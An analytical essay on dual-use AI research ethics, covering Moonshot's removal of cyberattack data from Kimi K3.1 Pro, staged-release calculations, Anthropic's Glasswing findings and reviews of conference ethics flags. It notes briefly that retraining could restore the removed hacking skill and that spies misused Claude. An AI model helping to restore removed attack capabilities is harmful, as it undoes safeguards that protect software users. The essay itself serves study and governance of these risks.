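Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on the Chinese AI company Moonshot's stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. If errors are independent, an answer with ten claims would be entirely correct 42% of the time instead of 7%. Stress test questions are presumably harder than the ones people usually ask, so the benefit in ordinary use would differ.

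Accuracy matters most to people who can't check an answer. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not notice a false claim until it does harm, whereas a programmer whose code fails a test learns about the mistake at once. A claim of medical benefit is stronger if researchers test the kinds of questions that patients and doctors ask and report how often a wrong answer would be dangerous. Higher exam scores are weaker evidence because they don't show whether anyone would have acted on the mistakes.

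Misuses also differ in how much they depend on accuracy. Swindlers and propagandists want text that people believe, and much of it is deliberately false. Hackers need facts but can often test what a model tells them. Someone trying to make a poison or grow a dangerous microbe also needs facts, but testing them is slow, expensive and risky. A model that mixes invented steps with real ones seriously hinders that person, and a more accurate model removes this obstacle unless it refuses to answer.

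In biology and chemistry, therefore, the same accuracy can do a lot of good and a lot of harm. An author who claims that a method improves biomedical answers should report results for ordinary medical questions separately from results for questions about dangerous agents. From a single average, readers might not be able to tell a method that helps patients very little and poisoners a lot from one that helps only patients. The author can publish the change in score on the dangerous questions without publishing the questions.

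### Removing dangerous skills from training

Moonshot tried to make its new model, K3.1 Pro, better at most things while limiting its hacking ability. The model has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that Moonshot also tested a version trained with that material included, measuring how many real software flaws each model could exploit.

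| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The score rose by 47.7 points with the removal and would have risen by 57.2 without it, so about five-sixths of the gain in hacking ability remained. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up for that by trying again. Two tries with the released model would succeed 96% of the time if attempts were independent, but they probably aren't, since the removal may have left the model unable to solve certain tasks however often it tries.

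General skill is the most likely reason so much hacking ability survived. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company started from K3 and trained it further in hundreds of fields, with substantially more computation than before. That training included long programming projects, on which the model's score rose from about 56% to 61%. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Filtering out texts about attacks doesn't remove that knowledge, or anything about hacking that K3 had learned earlier.

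Moonshot aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do, rather than to make its model harmless, and by that standard the filtering worked. The unfiltered version would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's open model, while the released version scored 4.7 points below it, so attackers already had access to a better tool. But this result depends on the comparison model, and a company that always stays just behind its most permissive rival will still release more dangerous models every year.

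Moonshot's comparison is a good example for other researchers because it separates the effect of the removal from that of the rest of training. Readers could not have told from the 81% figure alone whether the removal had done anything. Comparing the released model only with K3 would have shown hacking ability more than doubling, and readers might have concluded that the removal had failed completely.

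Researchers could make such a comparison more informative by retraining the released model on a modest amount of the removed material and measuring how quickly the skill returns. Attackers could do the same, since plenty of writing about cyberattacks is public. If a few hours of training restored the missing 9.5 points, the removal would stop only people who didn't retrain the model.

They could also run both versions on ordinary work to measure how much the removal hurts honest users. Security teams would notice a loss first, because they use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their own systems before an intruder does. Anthropic made this argument for continuing to develop Claude after the espionage campaign, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. If the removal lowered attackers' and defenders' success by the same amount, it would be hard to justify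 as a safety measure.

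## Weighing benefit against misuse and choosing how to publish

After listing whom a method helps and whom it may harm, an author still has to decide what to release, to whom and when. That decision depends on how much sooner the benefits and harms will occur because of the paper. A robust person detector may eventually protect thousands of pedestrians and expose thousands of protesters, but if another group would have published it a month later, the paper only brings those effects forward by a month.

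### What the paper adds

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps attackers, who would misuse it, more than defenders, who try to prevent the harm. When police use surveillance to track protesters, the police are the attacker in this sense, and a protester in a disguise is the defender. A robustness paper would reverse these labels.

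Publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. However, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing and that earlier papers already contain most of it. They want researchers to ask themselves what they would like the whole field to decide. Otherwise a hundred groups could each publish a small improvement, each say correctly that it changed little, and together produce a system that none of them would have released alone.

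This reasoning is convincing for unpublished papers, since their authors could still decide not to publish them. It goes too far when similar defences are already public, because withholding one more protects hardly anyone. A reasonable estimate of a paper's marginal contribution therefore subtracts what people can already use, but is more cautious about subtracting what rivals might publish next year.

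Researchers who discount the harm of publishing a method because criminals would soon have got it from rivals anyway must also discount the benefit, since carmakers would have got it from those rivals too.

### Who can use it

A paper matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A national intelligence agency might develop its own robust detector, and a small police department might not know what to do with the paper. But a company that sells cameras to police departments and has a few competent engineers could gain a lot.

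A publication's idea is most useful to strong research groups, its code to less skilled users, and its trained model to people who can't afford to train one. Coding agents have probably weakened these distinctions since 2020, because someone who once needed the released code can now ask an agent to write it from the paper.

Defenders benefit from a paper only if they learn something new from it, an effective remedy exists, and the remedy reaches the people who need it. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

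Protesters who wear printed patches to hide from cameras can use a published detector to learn that their patches no longer work and to test new ones at home. But they have to hear about the detector, find a disguise that works and persuade other protesters to wear it, while a camera company can update all its cameras at once. Robustness research therefore tends to help whoever runs the system sooner than it helps the people being watched.

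Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing a significant fraction of AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They argued from examples and did not measure outcomes. They also left out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

### Whether safety work also adds general ability

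*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) counts adversarial robustness as safety research, but asks researchers to check that a safety method does more than make models generally more capable. More capable models can avoid some mistakes, but people can also use them to do more harm. The check requires measuring how much the method improves both the safety score and scores on ordinary tasks, such as classifying photographs.

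Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained to handle. More accurate image models usually detect anomalies better too, so a method that improves both by the usual amounts provides no more safety than ordinary progress would have. The test of marginal contribution therefore also applies to benefits, and a method would pass it if it improved detection without changing accuracy.

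Adversarial training passes the check easily, since it usually lowers clean accuracy. A person detector that defeats disguises would also pass, even if only police forces wanted it, because the check detects contributions to general ability but not to a particular harmful use. An author can cover both by adding a third measurement, such as how often the detector finds people who are trying to hide.

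The check is harder to pass for work on language models, because truthfulness and general ability tend to improve together. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on honesty and on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but better-matched confidence would also have reduced the amount of checking that the spies who used Claude had to do.

### A worked decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robust detector does 10 units of good a year in cars and *m* units of harm a year in surveillance, in any unit that makes the two comparable. If the author publishes everything now, carmakers and surveillance agencies both get the detector 12 months earlier than they otherwise would, for a net effect of 10 − *m* units.

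The author could instead give the detector to carmakers after three months and to everybody else after nine. Carmakers would then get it nine months early and surveillance agencies three months early, for a net effect of 7.5 − 0.25*m*. This staged release is better than full release when

$$7.5-0.25m \;>\; 10-m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \;>\; \frac{2.5}{0.75}\approx 3.3$$

Full release is best if *m* is below 3.3, and staged release is best if *m* is between 3.3 and 30. Above 30, publishing nothing is best because its net effect is zero and staged release does more harm than good.

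The author doesn't need to define a unit for harm and benefit, because only their ratio matters. With these delays, staged release is better than full release if the detector's harm in surveillance is more than a third of its benefit in cars. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Guess | Staged release beats full release if *m* is above | Non-publication beats staged release if *m* is above |
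|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.3 | 30 |
| Carmakers wait 1 month instead of 3 | 1.1 | 37 |
| Carmakers wait 6 months | 6.7 | 20 |
| Surveillance agencies wait 6 months instead of 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Surveillance agencies wait 3 months | 10 | 10 |
| The benefit is 1 unit a year instead of 10 | 0.33 | 3 |

Staged release can be the best choice only if it keeps the method from misusers, such as surveillance agencies, for longer than from the people it is meant to help, such as carmakers. If both wait equally long, the delay reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion, so an author who expects more good than harm should publish everything, and one who expects more harm should publish nothing.

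The answer usually depends mostly on the guess about harm. Changing the delays moves the first threshold between about 1 and 10, but nobody has measured how much harm a better person detector does, and careful authors could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The benefit is uncertain too, and may be closer to 1 unit than 10 because published attacks mostly failed on commercial cars. Staged release would then be better even if the harm were fairly small.

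Authors can still decide without knowing *m*. Suppose it is either 1 or 20. If *m* is 1, staged release is worth 7.25 units and full release 9, so full release is better by 1.75. If *m* is 20, staged release is worth 2.5 and full release −10, so staged release is better by 12.5. Staged release therefore has the higher expected value if the chance that *m* is 20 is above 1.75/14.25, or about one in eight. Authors who choose staged release can also release everything later, but they can't take back a model once it is published.

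USENIX asks authors to state and justify their assumptions about how likely different outcomes are. In this example, they would give the ratio of harm to benefit and the two delays. Readers who disagreed with a guess could then substitute their own.

### How long withholding can last

The example assumes that surveillance agencies would otherwise have waited a year for the detector. Nobody has measured such delays for robustness methods, but there is some evidence for whole models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best models that anyone can download and looked up when a commercial model had first reached them. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

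The gap may be longer for dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a gap of six to seven months with a newer model and different tests.

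These figures suggest that a company that withholds a model delays most misusers by months, not years. The delay could be longer, because Raschka compared open models with commercial models that were already on sale, and rivals might take longer to match one they had never been able to use. Raschka also notes that the companies may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the true technical gap longer than 93 days.

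If a rival would publish an equivalent detector after three months, full release brings the good and the harm forward by three months instead of 12. Making carmakers wait three months would then gain them nothing, because they could use the rival's detector by that time. If the author gives them the detector after one month and withholds it from surveillance agencies, carmakers gain two months, worth 1.67 units, while full release is worth 2.5 − 0.25*m*.

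The threshold is still 3.3, but the choice matters much less. If *m* is 5, staged release is better by about 0.4 units, compared with 1.25 in the original example. A delay is therefore less valuable when the gap is short, but it still has some value provided that the people it is meant to help can act quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to relying on what rivals do, because many decisions to publish created the gap. Their rule makes sense for people who can coordinate, such as the organisers of a conference. A single author in Europe can't decide what a Chinese company releases, and so has to plan for what is likely to happen.

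### How quickly defenders act

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given defenders a head start on a large scale. Since April 2026, selected organisations have used the company's Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Security Affairs, it did not release Mythos Preview to everyone because other companies would soon have equally capable models and nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

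*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had reported all but 193 of these to the software's maintainers. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, which is about 4% of those reported and 0.6% of all findings.

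VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, shows that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before that date, while Anthropic's count of findings grew by nearly 12,000.

People have to check the findings, and that takes time. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and another six were minor. A volunteer who has to read such reports may have less time to repair serious flaws.

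AI can also write the repairs, but not always well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from earlier in 2026 on six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely blocked every route of attack without also changing how the program worked. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix.

The ledger makes Glasswing look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Some of the ledger's duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else had already repaired. Large companies with their own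 security teams seem to have used the head start much better than volunteers did.

Glasswing suggests that an author should ask a few carmakers whether they would adopt a robust detector before assuming 10 units of benefit. It isn't a reason to expect that only 4% would, because carmakers are large companies. If one carmaker in ten would install the detector, the benefit falls to 1 unit, as in the last row of the table, and publishing nothing becomes the best choice once *m* passes 3.

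Slow installation has a different effect from low adoption. If every carmaker needs six months to test the detector, the benefit comes six months later under every plan, so the comparison between plans hardly changes. But when a paper describes an attack, slow defenders make publication more dangerous, because attackers can use the attack until the fix is in place.

### Four ways to release a method

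Authors can release results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools at different times. Most release plans resemble one of the four in the table.

| Option | Who gets the method early | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | The harm is small, or misusers already have something equivalent |
| Paper now, code later | People who can rebuild it from the paper | The likely misusers have fewer skills than the people the method should help |
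| Access for defenders first | Organisations the author selects | The people who need it are few, easy to identify and ready to act |
| Non-publication | Only the researchers and perhaps their funder | The likely harm is much larger than the benefit |

Full release lets other researchers check the results. This is particularly important in robustness research because defences often fail independent tests. The worked example omits this benefit. An author could account for it by assigning a higher benefit to full release, or get part of it by giving the code to a few independent testers.

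**Delaying the release of code** has a mixed record. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that criminals could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom couldn't have done what the students did.

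Delaying the release of code was a better safeguard in 2019 than it is now, because coding agents can help rebuild a method from its paper. Even without them, Wang and colleagues rebuilt three traffic sign attacks whose inventors had not released code. When the concern is surveillance, a delay often hinders a small carmaker or a university hospital more than a national intelligence agency, which can afford to rebuild the method. Delay works better against scammers and stalkers, who have less money and fewer engineers.

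**Giving defenders access first** requires the author to decide who counts as a defender. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now sorts applicants for its security models into three tiers of access. A university group has no staff to run such a system, but it could share a detector with a handful of carmakers under a licence that forbids using it to identify people in crowds.

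When authors share robustness research early, they should choose recipients by what their systems do rather than by how often they are attacked. A company that runs face recognition for a secret police force faces many attacks and would have a good claim to early access if attacks were the criterion. Authors should also expect a leak eventually, so their plan should still be acceptable if the delay is shorter than they hoped.

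**Non-publication** keeps a method from outsiders, but the people who already have it can still use it. If a camera company builds a defence into every camera and publishes nothing, protesters face the same detector without knowing that their disguises no longer work, so publication would help them. Non-publication protects people only if the researchers and their funder also don't use the method, or if nobody has built it yet.

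### Attack papers that promise to help defenders

Researchers who publish attacks usually say that they are helping defenders. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that generates fake news, to study the threat and improve detection. The team published the code but for several months shared the larger versions of the model only with researchers who asked. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed one of Grover's developers, trace the justification to computer security: criminals can easily build their own tools, defenders need to know about the attack, and secrecy doesn't work.

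They think these arguments are often right about software flaws but less reliable for AI. Grover could help detect its own articles. But when the team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many similar examples. A criminal with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. And even a perfect detector wouldn't help if websites didn't use it.

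The case for publication is stronger if defenders can respond at once. Anthropic has reported that its models can work out which flaw a newly published security fix repairs and build an attack on computers that don't have the fix yet. The company presents this as a warning to install updates faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result, in which an open model built attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received.

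Attackers learn little from such a general warning, since they already have the model and can read the fixes. Firefox's developers learn that they need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which they control. The authors can make this argument without publishing the attacks.

Giving defenders time is also becoming harder. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the company up to 90 days to fix it before telling the public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand objects that this practice assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. Glasswing's figures partly support Anand's objection. Its duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, which VulnCheck interprets as other people finding the same flaws.

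So far, attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or early warnings may have let defenders fix them in time. The count fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either a shorter or a longer delay.

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, show how an ethics statement can be more specific. One example is a tool they had built to find flaws in the networking software of small devices. They list those affected, including the software's maintainers, the companies that build it into products, the users of those products and the adversaries. They distinguish the risk that adversaries could exploit the published flaws before anyone fixes them from the risk that adversaries could use the tool to find new flaws in other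 software.

These risks need different precautions. Telling the maintainers early reduces the first risk but not the second, which depends on whether the author releases the tool. In many ethics statements, the authors mention only that they told the affected company. For a new attack on image models, the risk from reuse is often larger, because the same method may work on hundreds of models whose owners the authors have never contacted.

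In a useful statement, researchers would explain which defenders did not already know about the attack, what those defenders can do about it, how long that will take and what the researchers held back in the meantime. Researchers who publish attacks on image models will often find it difficult to explain what defenders can do. Adversarial training offers only partial protection, so a warning may leave defenders with a known problem and no good remedy. The warning could still persuade a bank not to rely on face recognition alone, and the researchers should then say that this is the response they want.

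### When weighing is not enough

In the worked example, 10 units of good for car passengers and 5 units of harm to protesters count as a gain of 5, although the protesters receive none of it. This method is consequentialist, meaning it compares the results of each option. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) contrasts it with deontological ethics, which is concerned with duties and with rights such as privacy and autonomy. USENIX accepts either approach, or both.

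On a strict rights-based view, researchers who expect the police to use their detector to identify peaceful protesters should not hand it over, however many pedestrians it would save. The researchers could object that the police, not they, would be violating the protesters' rights. That objection is fair if the method is general and they know nothing about the police's plans, but weak if the police paid for the work or the researchers tested the detector on film of demonstrations.

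They could also object that pedestrians have a right to life, so withholding the detector wrongs them too. Many people who believe in rights would answer that harming someone is worse than failing to help, but few would apply this without limit. If the detector would save thousands of lives and expose one protester to a small fine, refusing to publish it would be hard to defend. People who believe in rights therefore still have to judge how serious each effect is.

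Rights are probably more useful for ruling out particular options than for ranking all of them. An author might refuse to release a dataset of protesters' faces without their consent, whatever the benefit, and then weigh the remaining options. For the detector that resists printed patches, the author could release a version without the second box, which marks a person as someone who tried to hide. A police force could easily put the box back, so removing it barely changes the expected harm, but the author would not have supplied a tool for picking out people in disguise.

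## Reviewing an assessment and seeing whether it changes the research

Authors have a strong reason to listen to a reviewer while a conference is deciding on their paper, and much less reason after it rejects the paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that a conference rejected after reviewers flagged them on ethical grounds. Most authors later published the work with different wording or no relevant change. A reviewer who wants the research to change, and not only the text, therefore has to think about what to ask for.

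### What follows an ethics flag

At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, a reviewer raises a flag by ticking a box on the review form. What happens next differs between conferences and changes from year to year. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, describe the procedure at NeurIPS in 2021, the first year in which it could reject papers on ethical grounds:

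1. An ordinary reviewer flagged the paper, chose a category of concern and could explain the problem.
2. Ethics reviewers joined the discussion and wrote their own reviews. By then the authors had already seen their ordinary scores.
3. The authors could reply.
4. The area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighed both kinds of review and made a decision.
5. In rare cases the chair accepted the paper on condition that the authors made certain changes. Only then did anyone check the changes before acceptance.

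The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive". It led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds, according to Nishi and colleagues.

Three of the four leading security conferences have ethics committees. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, including former chairs of these committees, for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. One or two committee members read a flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. A few controversial papers have appeared with a statement about their ethics on the first page, but readers who find an earlier copy online may never see it.

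A committee usually sees only the papers that reviewers flag, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical work can miss a problem. This is especially likely with robustness papers, because the reviewers come from the same field as the authors, most of whom present robustness as good in itself. One of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested that committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers, which would show how much reviewers miss.

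### What changed in 446 rejected papers

ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, even when it rejects the paper. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though they do not adjust for the conference's growth. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected.

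The researchers searched a database of publications for later versions of these papers, read 601 likely matches and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project. For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims, limitations or a discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
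| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors kept the methods and procedures that had caused the concern. In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as adding safety tests, removing identifying details, obtaining consent or restricting access to data.

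The 83% figure somewhat understates how useful flags are. Some flags are mistaken and require no change, and sometimes new wording is exactly what the reviewer wanted. For example, the 2026 NeurIPS handbook lists failing to discuss dual use as a clear ethics concern. An author who adds the discussion has dealt with the concern, but this study would count the change as mainly wording.

The study also misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Nishi and colleagues traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. If flags had ended one in ten of the 1,411 untraced projects, that would be about 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that changed. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes while the reviewers still had influence.

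But flags may not have caused all 76 changes, because authors also revise methods for other reasons. One author recruited 5,000 people to label data again, but described the main criticism as "really about my presentation".

The flags cover every ethical topic, and the counts do not separate robustness papers from the rest. The share of real changes could easily be lower for robustness, because an author can delete names from a dataset and keep most of the paper, but a person detector that resists disguises is harmful to a protester because it does what it was designed to do.

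Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen for variety. During the discussion, authors often made partial concessions that did not appear in the later version of the paper. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews and three accepted. One thought that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. The interviews may help explain why authors behave as they do, but three are too few to show how common these views are.

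The coin flip fairly describes the chance that reviewers miss a concern about a paper. If each reviewer independently had a one in four chance of raising it, a new panel of four would miss it 32% of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup>). If the chance were one in ten, they would miss it 66% of the time. Someone Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

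### Why the wording changes first

Ethics reviewers often ask for changes to what a paper says. Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. They asked for a problem to be identified or discussed in 49 reviews, and for the harm to be reduced in 26. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions, though this is a small change when the suggestion is to add a paragraph. The sample may also make authors seem more cooperative than they are, because it leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are private.

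Some ethics reviewers excused authors because the problem was common to the whole field. One decided that misuse of a certain type of image generator was a concern, but not a particularly unusual one, and should not prevent acceptance. This is reasonable for a single paper, but it doesn't account for Shevlane and Dafoe's warning that many small improvements can add up.

The impact statements from the same conference were no more ambitious. After NeurIPS made them optional, only 33% of accepted papers included one. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 of them and put one into practice in five. In 33, they blamed potential harm on malicious users. One paper on verifying neural networks, for example, warned that an adversary could exploit the flaws that verification exposes. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider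 harm from well-intentioned users. For a robustness paper, those users could include a police force that uses a detector lawfully.

By the time anyone reviews a paper, the researchers have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Real changes are hard at that point because repeating the experiments may take months, while adding a paragraph about limitations takes an hour.

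Researchers also have little help earlier on. In a 2023 study, Do and colleagues interviewed academic computing researchers. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) report in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* that many of those interviewed lacked training in anticipating unintended consequences and had few chances to work with people who could help. Thinking about consequences could also conflict with the wish to publish quickly. Do and colleagues distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones, which is useful for robustness research. Few researchers who make face recognition work on masked faces intend to expose protesters, but most could anticipate that harm if they considered who wears masks.

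Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at private companies, where results can quickly become part of a product. Four things affected whether the researchers considered harm to society: their relationship with product teams, a culture that valued innovation and speed, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of tools and procedures. University ethics boards don't solve this problem. They protect people who take part in a study and deliberately avoid judging how its findings might affect society, often because the law forbids it. A researcher who trains a detector on public images may never need to consult an ethics board.

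These studies suggest that many authors act sensibly given their situation. They have finished the work, one reviewer objects, the other reviewers want better experiments, and a new panel may not mention the objection. Rewriting the introduction is the easiest response that might satisfy everyone.

### The rejections at USENIX Security

The USENIX Security Symposium tried a stronger incentive in 2025. It told reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, so it required every paper to have an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues report that this surprised many authors. The symposium rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two cycles, mainly because of missing ethics sections.

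According to official totals quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025), the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. These totals cover every kind of breach, not just ethical ones. If these are the rejections Hantke and colleagues describe, the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and the chairs rejected at most about 9% of submissions in the second cycle for breaking the rules.

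Authors evidently learned to follow the rules, but it is less clear whether they thought harder about ethics. More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for this conference than for any other. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. People who agree to an interview about research ethics also probably care about it more than most.

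The best argument for a compulsory section is that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Many robustness papers fit that description. Requiring the section can make these authors start thinking about ethics, but somebody still has to judge what they write.

### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can judge the impact statement of a robustness paper with five questions:

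1. **Who benefits?** The statement should name someone who would use the method and a failure it would prevent. "Safety-critical applications" names neither.
2. **Who would want the system to fail?** It should name these people, including any who have a good reason.
3. **What does the paper add?** The comparison should be with the best method that people can already use, in cost as well as accuracy.
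4. **What is the evidence?** The authors should cite a result, an incident or a patent, and should hold benefits and harms to the same standard.
5. **Why this release?** They should say what they are releasing, to whom and when, and give their reasons.

A statement can pass even if the reviewer rejects its conclusion, because the questions only test whether a reader has enough information to disagree. Authors who prove a theorem about abstract classifiers can also pass by answering that they know of no particular beneficiary or opponent, provided that they don't claim a practical benefit, such as safer cars, in the introduction.

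If an answer is missing, the reviewer should ask the authors to test something rather than add discussion. "Does the detector still find people who wear scarves?" is a better request than "Please discuss surveillance." After a rejection, authors can easily delete a paragraph they promised to add, but they have less reason to discard an experiment they have already run.

### Testing and rewriting a real statement

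*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make an image classifier more robust without retraining it. The method sets very small internal values to zero at certain points in the network, which is meant to limit how much a layer can amplify a small change in the input. In one experiment, the cutoff at each point was 1/256 of the largest value the network produced there on the training images. Scanning the images to set the cutoffs typically takes a few minutes.

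They added the method to leading public models that had already gone through adversarial training, with these results:

| Test images | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.69% | 71.70% | 93.25% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.00% | 75.22% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 60.04% | 78.92% | 78.88% |

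Chen and colleagues answered "not applicable" to the NeurIPS checklist question about impacts on society. They explained that their main goal was to design reliable models, and added, "This work is unlikely to have a negative social impact."

That line answers none of the five questions, although the paper contains most of the answers. The introduction names medicine and self-driving cars as fields where the cost of adversarial training is an obstacle, so there are possible beneficiaries. It also warns that one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. That is hard to reconcile with "not applicable", which NeurIPS reserves for work with no impact on society.

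Chen and colleagues cite a T-shirt that hides its wearer from person detectors and a hat that defeats face recognition as examples of attacks that threaten real applications. Some people who wear such things are avoiding surveillance, and they might want the system to fail.

The paper's method improves accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but it makes a larger contribution by saving compute. Adversarial training usually takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training, and anyone who already has an adversarially trained model can add this method with almost no extra compute.

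The evidence is weaker on both sides. The experiments use standard collections of everyday pictures, so they don't show an effect on cars, scans or surveillance. One result is also a reason for caution, because a higher cutoff raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 81% against a single attack but only from 60% to 62% against a standard set of four. A defence can make one attack search badly without making the model much safer. Chen and colleagues ran several checks for this problem and concluded that their method does not have it.

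Their plan to submit the models to a public leaderboard appears elsewhere in the checklist, without a discussion of who might use them. In fairness, NeurIPS exempts generic algorithms, and the method comes close to being one. A reviewer should ask for a better statement, not for rejection. It could read:

> This method makes image classifiers slightly harder to fool. It could help hospitals or carmakers that already run adversarially trained models and cannot afford to retrain them, but the experiments include no medical or driving data. Police forces could also apply it to person detectors or face recognition, making it harder for people to avoid surveillance by wearing adversarial clothing or hats. The experiments do not show how well it would work on those systems. On three standard benchmarks, it adds 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of robust accuracy to leading public models. It takes a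 few minutes on a common graphics processor, so it mainly reduces the computation needed for robustness. Withholding the code would not protect anyone, because it can be rebuilt from the ten lines in the paper. The modified models, which classify everyday objects and animals, will go to a public leaderboard so that others can check the results.

This statement is about 150 words, slightly longer than the typical NeurIPS statement in 2020. It describes a possible harm without exaggerating it, and most readers would probably conclude that the harm is small. A reviewer could still ask the authors to add the method to a public person detector and count how many people with printed patches the detector finds. This test should be fairly quick because the method needs no retraining. If the count rose sharply, the authors would have to revise the statement, and perhaps their release plan.

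### Reviewing earlier

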